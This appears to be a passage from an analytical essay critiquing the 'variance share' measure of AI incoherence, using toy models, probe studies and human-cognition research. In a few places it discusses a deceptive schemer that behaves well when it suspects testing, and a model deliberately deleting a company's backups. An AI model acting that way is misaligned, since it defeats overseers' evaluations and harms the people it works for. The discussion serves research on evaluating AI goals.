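The best argument for the variance share is that it distinguishes between models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each pass half of all runs. The first passes each test on half of its runs, so its share is 0.5. The second always passes half of the tests and never passes the rest, so its share is 0. This difference matters to a developer because rerunning failed tests would help the first model but not the second, which either lacks some ability or is doing something other than what the developer wants on the tests it fails.

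The general relation shows what the share adds to accuracy. Let A be the average pass rate and S the average squared distance of the individual tests' pass rates from A. Then

VARIANCE SHARE = A − S / (1 − A)

For a given average pass rate A, the share is highest, and equal to A, when every test has the same pass rate. It falls as failures repeat more on the same tests, and reaches zero when each test always passes or always fails. If the average also changes, a rise in the share may reflect better accuracy, less concentrated failures, or both.

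*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* deals with a similar problem by dividing an agent's variance by the largest variance possible at its accuracy, A. For unit tests, that maximum is A(1 − A), so the correction amounts to dividing the variance share by A. If a model passes each test on 40% of its runs, its share is 0.4 and its corrected figure is 1, meaning that its results are as scattered as its accuracy allows. A second model always passes half of the tests and passes each of the others on 80% of its runs. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its share is 0.8, but its corrected figure is 0.89. The second model has twice the share, although its results are less scattered by this standard.

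Hägele and colleagues hoped that the variance share would separate the type of error from the error rate. It does when answers are numbers, because multiplying every deviation by ten leaves the share unchanged. It doesn't with a single unit test, because the pass rate p determines both the share and the error rate. Sohl-Dickstein argued in the LessWrong discussion that AI companies work hard to reduce the error rate but put no meaningful pressure on the split between bias and variance. But with pass/fail scores, a company that raises the pass rate on a test from 0.5 to 0.9 also raises the variance share from 0.5 to 0.9.

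Comparing the variance share of small and large models is therefore the least reliable use of it, since those comparisons involve the largest differences in accuracy. The finding that the share rises with reasoning length is better supported, because the rise also appeared between shorter and longer runs on the same questions, which were about equally accurate.

### Size and stakes

Even an accurate variance share doesn't show how many errors a model makes or how much harm they do. RobertM, who wrote the critical LessWrong post, imagined a model with a variance of 10⁻³ and a bias of 10⁻⁶, which would give it a variance share of about 0.999. RobertM asked why anyone should infer from this that the model will not coherently pursue goals contrary to their interests.

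If the second number stands for squared bias, the example describes a system that passes a test on 999 runs out of 1,000. Its variance is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 10⁻³, and its squared bias is 0.001², or 10⁻⁶. On the remaining run, the system might leave out a comma or deliberately delete a company's backups. Either counts as one failure, so the variance share is 0.999 in both cases. A harmless system that leaves out the same comma on every run has a variance share of 0.

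RobertM's example therefore shows that a high share doesn't rule out deliberate harm. It also shows that the share is a poor measure of danger in general, since it doesn't account for how much harm a failure causes. But the example gives no reason to think that such a system's rare failures would be deliberate, and in most cases an ordinary mistake seems more likely.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would be a much better position, because he expected that any goal training had not instilled would vary between instances and over time. He granted that things could still go wrong, and he made an exception for models that developers had directly trained towards a bad goal.

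Whether the position is better depends on the alternative. The variance-dominated system has advantages over one with the same total error, all of it bias, which always fails one particular test in 1,000 and always passes the rest. If the variance-dominated system's runs are independent, a majority vote among three of them fails only about three times in a million, whereas voting doesn't prevent a failure that occurs every time. Two given copies would also fail together only once in a million attempts, so a plan that needs many copies to misbehave at the same moment would be very unlikely to succeed.

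These advantages matter less when a single bad run is enough to do the harm. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and a company deploys 1,000 independent copies for one run each, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%, and a vote afterwards can't restore deleted backups. Rare random failures are also harder to find in testing. A developer can discover a failure that always happens by running the relevant test once, but 30 runs have about a 97% chance of missing a failure that happens on one run in 1,000. Sohl-Dickstein's reply is convincing for harms that need many copies to act together or that developers can catch and undo, but much less convincing for a harm that one copy can do in one run.

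A commenter in the same discussion gave a different argument for the inference. A very capable system with a wrong objective should usually know the best way to achieve it, and would have no reason to choose at random unless doing so served the objective. Its failures should therefore tend to be consistent. On this argument, high variance and low bias in a powerful model count against the theory that AI systems become highly capable before they reliably adopt the goals their developers intend. The commenter was unsure how strong this evidence is.

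The algebra suggests that a high variance share is weak evidence when it comes from one test, because any system that almost always passes that test will have a share near 1. It is stronger evidence when it comes from many tests. A system with a high average pass rate could still have a share near zero if its few failures always fell on the same tests, such as those where the intended goal and a wrong goal call for different actions. A high share across varied tests makes that pattern less likely.

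RobertM answered that a deceptive schemer could look "incoherent" but friendly while someone is measuring it. If a schemer behaves well whenever it suspects a test, the only failures measured are its unintended mistakes. These may well be random, and the variance share would then contain no information about what the schemer does when it thinks nobody is checking.

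## Random error from uncertain or mistaken beliefs

A system can have the same goal on every run and still fail at random, because it has to act on beliefs about how to achieve that goal, and those beliefs may be wrong in a different way each time. An agent with unreliable beliefs goes wrong when it chooses what to do, which is earlier than in the archer's case, where gusts scattered the arrows in flight.

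### The treasure seeker

Suppose treasure lies behind one of three doors. On each run, a treasure seeker inspects the doors, makes a new estimate of how likely each is to hide the treasure, and opens the most likely one. Because the estimates are noisy, it opens the right door with probability 0.6 and each wrong door with probability 0.2. The seeker has the same goal on every run and always makes the best choice given its beliefs at the time.

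We can write each of the seeker's choices as three numbers, with 1 for the door the seeker opens and 0 for the others. The target is (1, 0, 0), and the Brier score is the squared distance between the choice and the target.

- Error: a right choice lies at distance 0. A wrong choice is off by 1 in two places, so its squared distance is 2. The seeker is wrong on 40% of runs, which gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.80.
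- Bias²: the average choice is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and its squared distance from the target is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24.
- Variance: the rest of the error, 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56.

The variance share is therefore 0.56 / 0.80 = 0.70. The table compares the seeker with a chooser that has no goal and opens doors at random, and with a seeker that wants something else, which is behind door 2.

| Chooser | Right door | Door 2 | Door 3 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
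|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure seeker | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| No goal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Seeker of door 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The treasure seeker has a higher variance share than the chooser with no goal, so treating a high share as a sign of having no stable goal would make the seeker look less goal-directed. Better information would raise the seeker's share further, to 0.85 if it found the treasure on 80% of runs. The logarithmic measure puts the two choosers in the same order. Correcting for accuracy doesn't separate them either, because both score 1 on a single pass/fail task.

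The seeker of door 2 gives the weak form of the argument some support, because it pursues a wrong goal with equally noisy estimates and most of its error is bias. With squared distances, variance's share of its error can't rise above 0.5 however noisy the estimates become, as long as it still opens door 2 most often and the other two doors equally often. With the logarithmic measure, the share can exceed 0.5. For example, it is about 0.67 if the seeker opens door 2 on half of its runs and each of the others on a quarter, so a steady pursuit of the wrong door would count as variance-dominated.

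### What has to differ between runs

Uncertainty alone doesn't produce variance. A seeker might be unsure where a treasure is hidden, giving door 1 a 40% chance, door 2 a 35% chance and door 3 a 25% chance. If these beliefs stay fixed and it always opens the most likely door, it opens door 1 every time. If the treasure is behind door 2, the seeker fails in the same way on every run, so all its error is bias, even though its goal is still to find the treasure.

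The treasure seeker's runs differ because the inspection changes from run to run. In a language model, the variation comes from the sampling of words. If the model reasons before answering, an early guess can influence everything that follows, so two runs that start out identical can end with different beliefs.

Agents that look things up can also gather different evidence from run to run. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. On about half of the questions, the runs of Llama 3.1 70B took different actions as early as the second step, and may have been reading different documents from then on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 diverged that early on only 4–6% of questions.

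Some of the data from Hägele and colleagues are consistent with models making a new estimate on each run. The probabilities that frontier models stated on the multiple-choice tests changed between runs, whereas a model with uncertain but stable beliefs would have stated the same probabilities each time. Part of that change may have come from the worked examples before the question, which also varied between runs.

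### A model's map of a grid

A model's beliefs aren't visible, so it is usually hard to tell whether a mistake came from a false belief. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read a model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through square grids to a marked goal, one step at a time. The model was shown the whole grid as text. It made ten runs on each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from empty to maze-like.

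As the grids got larger and had more walls, the model chose the best move less often and its moves varied more between runs. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. So the model seems to have responded to the route's layout rather than to accidental features of the text.

Arghal and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network, to recover the model's picture of the grid. The probe receives the coordinates of one cell and the model's activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. It predicts whether the cell contains a wall, open space, the goal or the agent. Repeating this for every cell produces a map. They then checked whether the model's moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. On average over the five grid sizes, 57.9% were. When they grouped the grids by wall density instead,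 the figure ranged from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% in sparse grids. They conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy pictures of the grid, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

These percentages are reported without a chance baseline, and even a map unrelated to the model's beliefs would make some wrong moves look right. Of the four possible moves, two are often equally good in open space, while usually only one is best in a maze. An arbitrary map would therefore make a given move optimal roughly a quarter to half of the time. The 88.4% for sparse grids is well above that range, but the 37.4% for mazes is not far above a quarter. The mazes also contain many more of the errors, with a third of moves wrong, compared with 5.5% in the sparse grids. A better baseline would come from repeating the calculation with true maps blurred at random by the same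 amount.

The probe is also inaccurate. It identified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% at the best grid size. It placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls, which matter most in a maze. Some errors in the decoded map may therefore come from the probe rather than the model.

The model evidently had information about the grid that the probe missed. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were optimal on the true grid, but only 82.5% were optimal on the decoded map. If the model had been acting on the decoded map, its moves should have fitted that map better. Depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid.

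Arghal and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because they had to pick one position each for the agent and the goal from a blurred map. When they allowed several candidate positions, the model's moves fitted the decoded maps better than they fitted the true grid. But more candidates give a move more ways to count as optimal, so adding arbitrary positions would also have improved the fit to some extent.

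They also ran patching experiments, copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Replacing the activations of a single layer, including the one from which they decoded the maps, never changed the model's next move in 456 attempts. The move changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model stated its action. Replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is close to showing it a different grid, so that change is unsurprising. The experiments therefore don't show that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves, but they don't rule it out either, because the relevant information may be spread over many layers.

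Some errors seem to have had another source. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key on 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Mistaken beliefs about where the walls were wouldn't explain this. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt.

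The decoded maps also can't explain variance on their own. The probe reads the model's activations before it samples any words, so those activations are the same on every run that reaches the same position in the same grid. A mistaken map at that point would push every run towards the same wrong move, which would count as bias. The runs diverge during the reasoning that follows, and by the end of that reasoning the model is almost certain of its move, so Arghal and colleagues had to measure its variability by counting moves over many runs. A second probe, trained to predict the model's next move, was right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards.

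A blurred map could still contribute to variance if the model interpreted it differently each time it reasoned. The model would then be much like the treasure seeker. But nobody has tested this on the grid data, and Arghal and colleagues did not split the failures into bias and variance.

### Disagreement and missing knowledge

Factual questions allow a more direct test, because researchers can check what a model knows or withhold information from it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) studied answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For instance, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

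Their measure, semantic entropy, starts from about ten answers to the same question. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p is the fraction of answers in a group, then

SEMANTIC ENTROPY = −Σ p ln p

The treasure seeker's choices have an entropy of 0.95, and the random chooser's have an entropy of 1.10. The random chooser, which has no goal, therefore scores higher on entropy, though not on variance share.

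Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy detects wrong answers across 30 combinations of models and question sets. They report an average AUROC of 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. They distinguish confabulation from errors that a model repeats because it learned them from bad data, and from lies told in pursuit of a reward.

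Such a correlation could arise merely because hard questions produce both errors and scatter. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) therefore varied the information while keeping the question the same. GPT-4o-mini answered 400 questions about short passages, ten times each, while van Buuren cut away more and more of the passage. Entropy rose at every cut, and was about 80% lower with the full passage than with none. For example, the model always correctly gave the theme of Super Bowl 50 as "Golden anniversary" when it had the passage, but without it guessed "Legacy Game" on one run and "Celebration of Champions" on another.

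This is strong evidence that missing information can cause scatter, because the task and instructions stayed the same and the scatter mostly disappeared once the model had the facts. It also undermines the inference from scattered answers to a missing goal, since adding a paragraph of text is unlikely to have created whatever aim the model had. But it doesn't prove that the model has a goal, because a look-up program could also return arbitrary answers when it finds no entry.

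Training may be one reason that language models' answers vary when the models are uncertain. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that in base models, which are trained only to predict text, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matches its chance of being right. Among questions where 70% of the samples agree, for example, the shared answer is right about 70% of the time. The paper suggests that training causes this match. If a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time but that answer was right only 60% of the time, the model could improve its predictions by giving it less often, and training is likely to find such an easy improvement. This should work only if the model can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer.

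However, Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the match breaks down after instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning, and when models write out a chain of thought. The models that Hägele and colleagues tested do write one out. The scatter in such a model's answers may still contain information about what the model doesn't know, but it isn't a reliable measure of it.

Missing knowledge can also produce errors that repeat. On 10.2% of van Buuren's questions, GPT-4o-mini was right with the passage and gave one stable wrong answer without it. Asked what AFC stands for in a question about American football, it kept naming the Asian football body with the same initials. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, saw this more often. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions that depended on a definition the model hadn't seen. It got 229 wrong at first, and on 93 of those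 it repeated the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. Supplying the definitions raised its accuracy from 70% to 97%, so most of the errors came from missing knowledge.

Disagreement between samples detected these errors poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.56 for common words that a document had redefined. The model probably used the ordinary meaning consistently, so its samples agreed even when they were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar figure, 0.58, for semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions. Samples seem to vary when a model lacks an answer, but to repeat the same error when a plausible wrong answer is available.

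The relation is weaker for agents. Mehta found that agents were 82–87% accurate on questions where their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% accurate where the runs followed four or more. Much of this gap reflects how hard the questions were. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was modest for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude, which was right on most questions anyway.

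Voting over three runs also helped Mehta's four agents very little, adding between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. By comparison, if the treasure seeker made three attempts and went with the majority, choosing at random when all three differed, it would find the right door about 70% of the time instead of 60%. Many of the agents' errors must therefore have repeated across runs. For Claude, 61% of errors fell on questions where its runs had behaved consistently.

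### Noisy inference in people

There is less doubt about the goal with human volunteers. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, showed people sequences of 2 to 16 "cards" at about three a second. Each card was a striped pattern tilted at some angle, and the volunteers had to say which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a certain tilt but contained many others, so a single card was weak evidence and the best strategy was to add up the evidence from all the cards. The volunteers did worse than they would have with this strategy, and their choices varied in ways the cards didn't explain.

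The noise could have entered when the volunteers saw the cards, when they weighed the evidence, or when they picked a response. Noise in picking a response enters only once, at the end, so it shouldn't grow with the number of cards, but the volunteers' variability did. Noise in vision could grow this way, but it would have had to be so large that people could barely distinguish tilts 19 degrees apart. In a second experiment, which sometimes asked only about the last card, they could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart. Drugowitsch and colleagues also fitted a model with all three sources of noise, in which the weighing of evidence accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second.

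That still leaves open whether the weighing was random. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that faulty inference is a major source of the variability that many models attribute to noise in the brain. Someone who consistently gives too much weight to the latest card will seem erratic to an observer who doesn't know about the habit. The review *Noise in Cognition* also notes that deterministic calculations could explain the volunteers' inefficiency.

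Drugowitsch and colleagues dealt with this in a third experiment by showing each sequence twice, at different times, without telling the volunteers. A fixed habit produces the same choice both times, but noise often produces different ones. Comparing the choices let them split the volunteers' departures from the ideal strategy into bias and variance, by the same logic as running a language model repeatedly on one task. Bias accounted for 33% of the departures with two decks and 37% with three, and variance for the rest. Inattention and fatigue are unlikely explanations, because the analysis allowed for occasional random responses and accuracy stayed steady throughout the sessions.

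So people were trying to name the right deck on every trial, and their departures from the best strategy were still mostly variance. The figure isn't directly comparable with the variance share in *The Hot Mess of AI*, because it measures distance from an ideal reasoner rather than from the right answer. The noise in people's choices probably arises in the brain's own computations, while a language model's comes from sampling words. But the result contradicts the assumption that a coherent goal would lead to the same outcome every time.

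The share of lost performance that comes from imprecise computation depends on the task. In a visual search experiment, *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* attributes 92.6% of the loss to imprecise computation when people could look for as long as they liked, but only about a third when the display lasted 67 milliseconds. People probably saw the brief display less accurately to begin with.

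## Random error from limited computation

An agent can have a fixed goal and accurate beliefs and still not have worked out what to do. Working it out takes time, and an agent that stops early acts on whatever it happened to consider. A chess player with ten seconds left wants to win as much as before, but might well choose a different move if given the same position and the same ten seconds again.

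### Deciding on a few samples

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues asked how much thinking is worth the time it takes. One of their examples is a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. The driver can't calculate the traffic across the whole city, but can imagine one way it might be today and see which route would be faster. Each imagined traffic pattern is a sample, and the driver imagines likelier patterns more often. After a set number of samples, the driver takes the route that was faster in most of them.

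Let p be the probability that the bridge is faster, given everything the driver knows, and let q be the probability that most of the samples favour the bridge. Then

ACCURACY = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is 0.7, a driver with unlimited time always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time. A driver who draws one sample takes the bridge on 70% of runs, and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Three samples raise this to 61%. Averaged over all values of p, accuracy is 50% with no samples, 67% with one and 70% with three. It cannot exceed 75%, so most of the benefit comes from the first sample.

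Suppose that acting takes five seconds, each sample takes one second, and the agent gains a point for a right choice and loses one for a wrong choice. In ten minutes, an agent that draws one sample per decision makes 100 decisions and ends with about 33 points. An agent that draws three makes 75 decisions and ends with 30. Vul and colleagues found that under these payoffs a single sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

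The variance share can't distinguish a hurried driver who uses this policy to look for the fastest route from one who doesn't care and tosses a coin. Suppose p is 0.7 in many choices, each repeated over many runs. The driver with unlimited time chooses the same route in every run, so all the error is bias and the variance share is 0. The one-sample driver has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and a total error of 0.42, so the share is 0.5. The driver who tosses a coin has a variance of 0.25 and a total error of 0.5, so the share is also 0.5. These last two shares are equal for any p below 1.

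Stopping early can also make longer runs look less coherent. Suppose the driver stops as soon as one route has won two samples. When the first two samples agree, the driver stops and takes the bridge 84% of the time. When they disagree, a third sample decides, and the driver takes the bridge only 70% of the time. The variance share is 0.36 for the short runs and 0.50 for the long ones, while accuracy falls only from 64% to 58%. This resembles the gap that Hägele and colleagues found between shorter and longer runs on the same question. Nobody has shown that language models decide this way, but the example shows that long runs can vary more just because they are the ones in which early samples disagreed.

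An agent with many options may not consider the same ones each time. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) shows that when options look alike beforehand and time is short, dividing the time evenly among a few of them works best. Someone with one afternoon to choose among forty similar flats should view a handful properly. The selection of flats to view is arbitrary, so the person could easily choose differently on another afternoon.

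People seem to base their decisions on few samples. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which participants estimated a cake's total baking time after being told it had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to ideal, but individual answers varied as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes. This variation is between people, though repeated guesses by one person also have independent errors.

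The argument assumes that a wrong choice does no more harm than a right one does good. That assumption fails for some decisions that matter for AI safety, such as whether to delete a database, where relying on a single quick thought would be indefensible. The argument therefore explains frequent, minor errors better than the industrial accidents that Hägele and colleagues have in mind.

### Slips that accumulate

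Agents can also make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and knowledge they needed for a long task, and the models still failed as the task got longer.

A simple model shows what such slips do to the variance share. A machine moves along a line in small steps. It aims for a point 1 unit away from where its developers want it to go, and this aim never changes. Every step adds an independent random slip with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the machine does nothing about it. The slips average out to zero, so the squared bias stays at 1. Their variances add up, at 0.3² = 0.09 per step, so after n steps

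VARIANCE SHARE = 0.09n / (1 + 0.09n)

With feedback correction, the machine removes a tenth of its current deviation from its own aim before each new slip. The variance then levels off at 0.09 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.47.

| Steps | Variance without feedback | Share without feedback | Variance with feedback | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
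| 100 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 90.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Without feedback, the machine's failures are bias-dominated for the first 11 steps and variance-dominated after that, although it has the same wrong aim throughout. With feedback, they stay bias-dominated however long the run lasts. The feedback never reduces the bias, because the machine corrects towards its own aim rather than the developers'.

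The argument from variance is strongest when a system's variance keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, because such growth means the system is not correcting its errors. It then lacks a goal in the sense of feedback correction, which is one of the senses that matter for safety.

The evidence comes from how the variance grows, not from its share of the error. If the machine's aim were correct, the bias would be zero and the variance's share would be 1 at every length, with or without feedback. Seeing the growth also requires measuring the same runs at successive steps, but for language models, Hägele and colleagues mostly compared final outcomes.

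The model also depends on scoring by distance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the textbook case in which any slip makes the whole task fail. If each step has a 1% chance of a slip, the agent succeeds on 90% of ten-step runs but 37% of hundred-step runs. On a single pass/fail test, the variance share equals the pass rate, so it would fall from 0.90 to 0.37 as the task grew from ten steps to a hundred.

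On SWE-bench, however, both the error and the variance share rose with the number of actions. Compounding slips alone can't explain both increases. For the variance share to rise along with the error, failures must also have become less concentrated on particular tests.

Real slips are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues found that models are more likely to make mistakes when the text they are working from contains their earlier mistakes, which is the opposite of feedback correction. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting models think before answering reduced it.

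### How well models correct themselves

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) suggests that models are weak at correcting their own errors. It used more than 200,000 simulated conversations to compare 15 models on requests made in a single message and on underspecified requests spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when requests were spread over several messages. The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew much wider. Models that made a mistake tended not to recover from it.

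Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had small open-weight models rewrite a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone, while the user increasingly pushed for something more casual. At each turn they measured how far a model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. The divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing. They then fitted a line to the turn-by-turn changes:

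CHANGE IN DIVERGENCE = a + b × CURRENT DIVERGENCE + NOISE

A negative b means that high divergence tends to fall, and Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a restoring force. Without reminders of the rules, b was −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −1.43 for the 8B version. For comparison, the machine that removes a tenth of each deviation has a b of −0.1.

The levelling off is reasonable evidence that errors did not accumulate over the eight turns. The slopes (b) are much weaker evidence of correction. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw, b would be −1, because an unusually high draw is usually followed by a lower one even when nothing corrects it. With reminders, b for the 8B model was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that each deviation is followed by a larger one in the opposite direction, which is inconsistent with the divergence levelling off. Eight turns are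 probably too few to estimate b well.

Hägele and colleagues looked for self-correction in the reasoning of the Qwen3 models by counting how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to the length of the text. Its frequency had no clear relation to the variance share on GPQA, but on MMLU the share was higher where "Wait" was more frequent. The MMLU result needn't mean that backtracking causes scatter, since there is more reason to backtrack when the reasoning is already going badly.

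Even where variance clearly grows, a system that corrects its errors can look like one that doesn't. One reason is that some actions are irreversible. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may notice immediately and try everything to get it back, but the outcome will be as bad as if it hadn't noticed. Hägele and colleagues expect irreversible actions to let variance build up in the real world.

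The other explanation is that the agent misperceives its situation. A navigator out of sight of land estimates the ship's position from its speed and heading, and steers back whenever the estimate is off course. An unnoticed current still carries the ship away, by a different amount on each voyage. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, failures typically began when an agent misread its situation, for example by believing an order had arrived when it hadn't. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake can stay in an agent's notes or tables, and the agent treats it as correct in later steps. The final result may be consistent with the notes and still be wrong.

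Misperception doesn't explain every failure in *Vending-Bench*. After misreading their situation, agents often went into irrelevant loops or abandoned the task, which does look like losing the goal. Agents may also be poor at spotting this kind of error. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors from outside.

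### A network trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also built a case with only one objective. They took a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steeply the bowl curves in each direction. Its curvature was 50 times as great in one direction as in another, which makes it awkward to descend. They wrote an ordinary program that goes downhill in steps of fixed length, and recorded 20,000 of its descents from random starting points, each 4,096 steps long.

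They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the program's next step from its current position, with both written out as digits. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, tiny compared with a language model. To test them, Hägele and colleagues ran each network for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 random points, feeding each new position back in. They computed bias and variance from the endpoints, with the bottom of the bowl as the target.

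Variance's share of the error rose during the descent for networks of every size. It plateaued at a lower level in the smallest networks, because they eventually could no longer follow the correct path and stagnated. Bias and variance both fell as networks got larger, but bias fell much faster, so the larger networks' remaining error was mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to maintain long coherent sequences of actions.

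The result is a problem for the strong form of the argument from variance. Every training example served the same objective, and the larger networks came close to it on average, yet their failures were variance-dominated. One could reply that the networks learned only to copy steps and never had the objective, but then the experiment can't show how quickly networks learn objectives either.

The variance here also differs from the variance between a language model's repeated runs. The networks always chose the most likely digit, so a network that starts twice from the same point follows the same path both times. If each starting point counts as a task, the variance between runs is zero and all the error is bias. Hägele and colleagues measured how the errors differ between starting points, and a network could have high variance by this measure by making the same mistake every time it reached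 a given position.

The program that the networks imitated also contributes some variance. Because its steps have a fixed length, it generally can't stop at the minimum, so it keeps stepping around it. Even a perfect copy of the program would end up in slightly different places around the minimum from different starting points, and its small error would be mostly variance. How much this matters depends on how large the networks' errors were compared with one step.

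In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity. The small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were inclined to go somewhere else. RobertM concluded that the result provides almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. A commenter replied that the key finding, that bias falls faster than variance, is at least some evidence that models learn the right targets before they become good general optimisers.

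RobertM's point seems stronger. If the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, the decline in bias shows growing ability. No network had a chance to learn a wrong target, because the training data contained only the right one. The commenter's reading would need support from an experiment in which a wrong objective also fitted the training data.

### What pooling runs can reveal

Extra computation can reduce variance without changing a system's goal. In the pooling experiment with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities that the answers gave to each option, in groups of up to 32, and compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers pooled.

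Any system whose runs are independent would show the same fall in variance, whatever its goals, because averaging E independent runs divides the variance by E. We can check this on the treasure seeker, which picks the right door out of three on 60% of runs, and on the chooser that opens doors at random.

| Chooser | Variance, one run | Variance, 32 runs pooled | Bias² | Share, one run | Share, 32 runs pooled |
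|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure seeker | 0.56 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| No goal | 0.67 | 0.021 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

Pooling makes both the treasure seeker and the random chooser look highly coherent, so the falling share of error from variance doesn't reveal which one has a goal. The average choice is more informative, because it favours the treasure door for the seeker but no door for the random chooser. An average that favours the right option shows that something is making the runs favour it.

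The goal sampler's temperatures averaged exactly the intended 20 degrees, though it didn't aim for 20 in any run. An average that matches the intended goal therefore doesn't show that a system pursued that goal in each run.

### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

An agent's steps in a single run can reveal its goal even when it fails to reach it. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed people animations of an agent trying to collect one of three coloured gems in a maze. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it would need, and got stuck at the second. The 18 viewers recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though the agent could no longer reach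 it.

Alanqary and colleagues built a computer model that draws the same kind of conclusion. In the model, the agent plans only a few steps ahead, with a planning budget that varies at random, and occasionally takes a step it didn't intend. The model infers which goals would best explain the steps so far, and it too arrived at the red gem. An older model, in which agents plan all the way to the end and err only in single steps, shifted towards the yellow gem because that was the only gem still reachable without a key.

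In a second experiment, the agent spelled words with lettered blocks, and the new model also assumed the agent could temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. When the agent stacked "paer", people and the new model inferred that it wanted "pear", while the older model favoured "reap". The new model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze experiment and 0.86 in the block experiment.

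So a failed run can be good evidence of a goal, and a measure that records only outcomes leaves that evidence out. The method would be harder to apply to language models because nobody can list everything a language model might be aiming at, whereas the viewers knew that the agent wanted one of three gems or one of five words. The method also assumes that the agent has a goal and is used only to identify which one. To test whether an agent has a goal at all, researchers would have to compare explanations that give it a goal with one in which it has none.

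### Losing the goal over a long context

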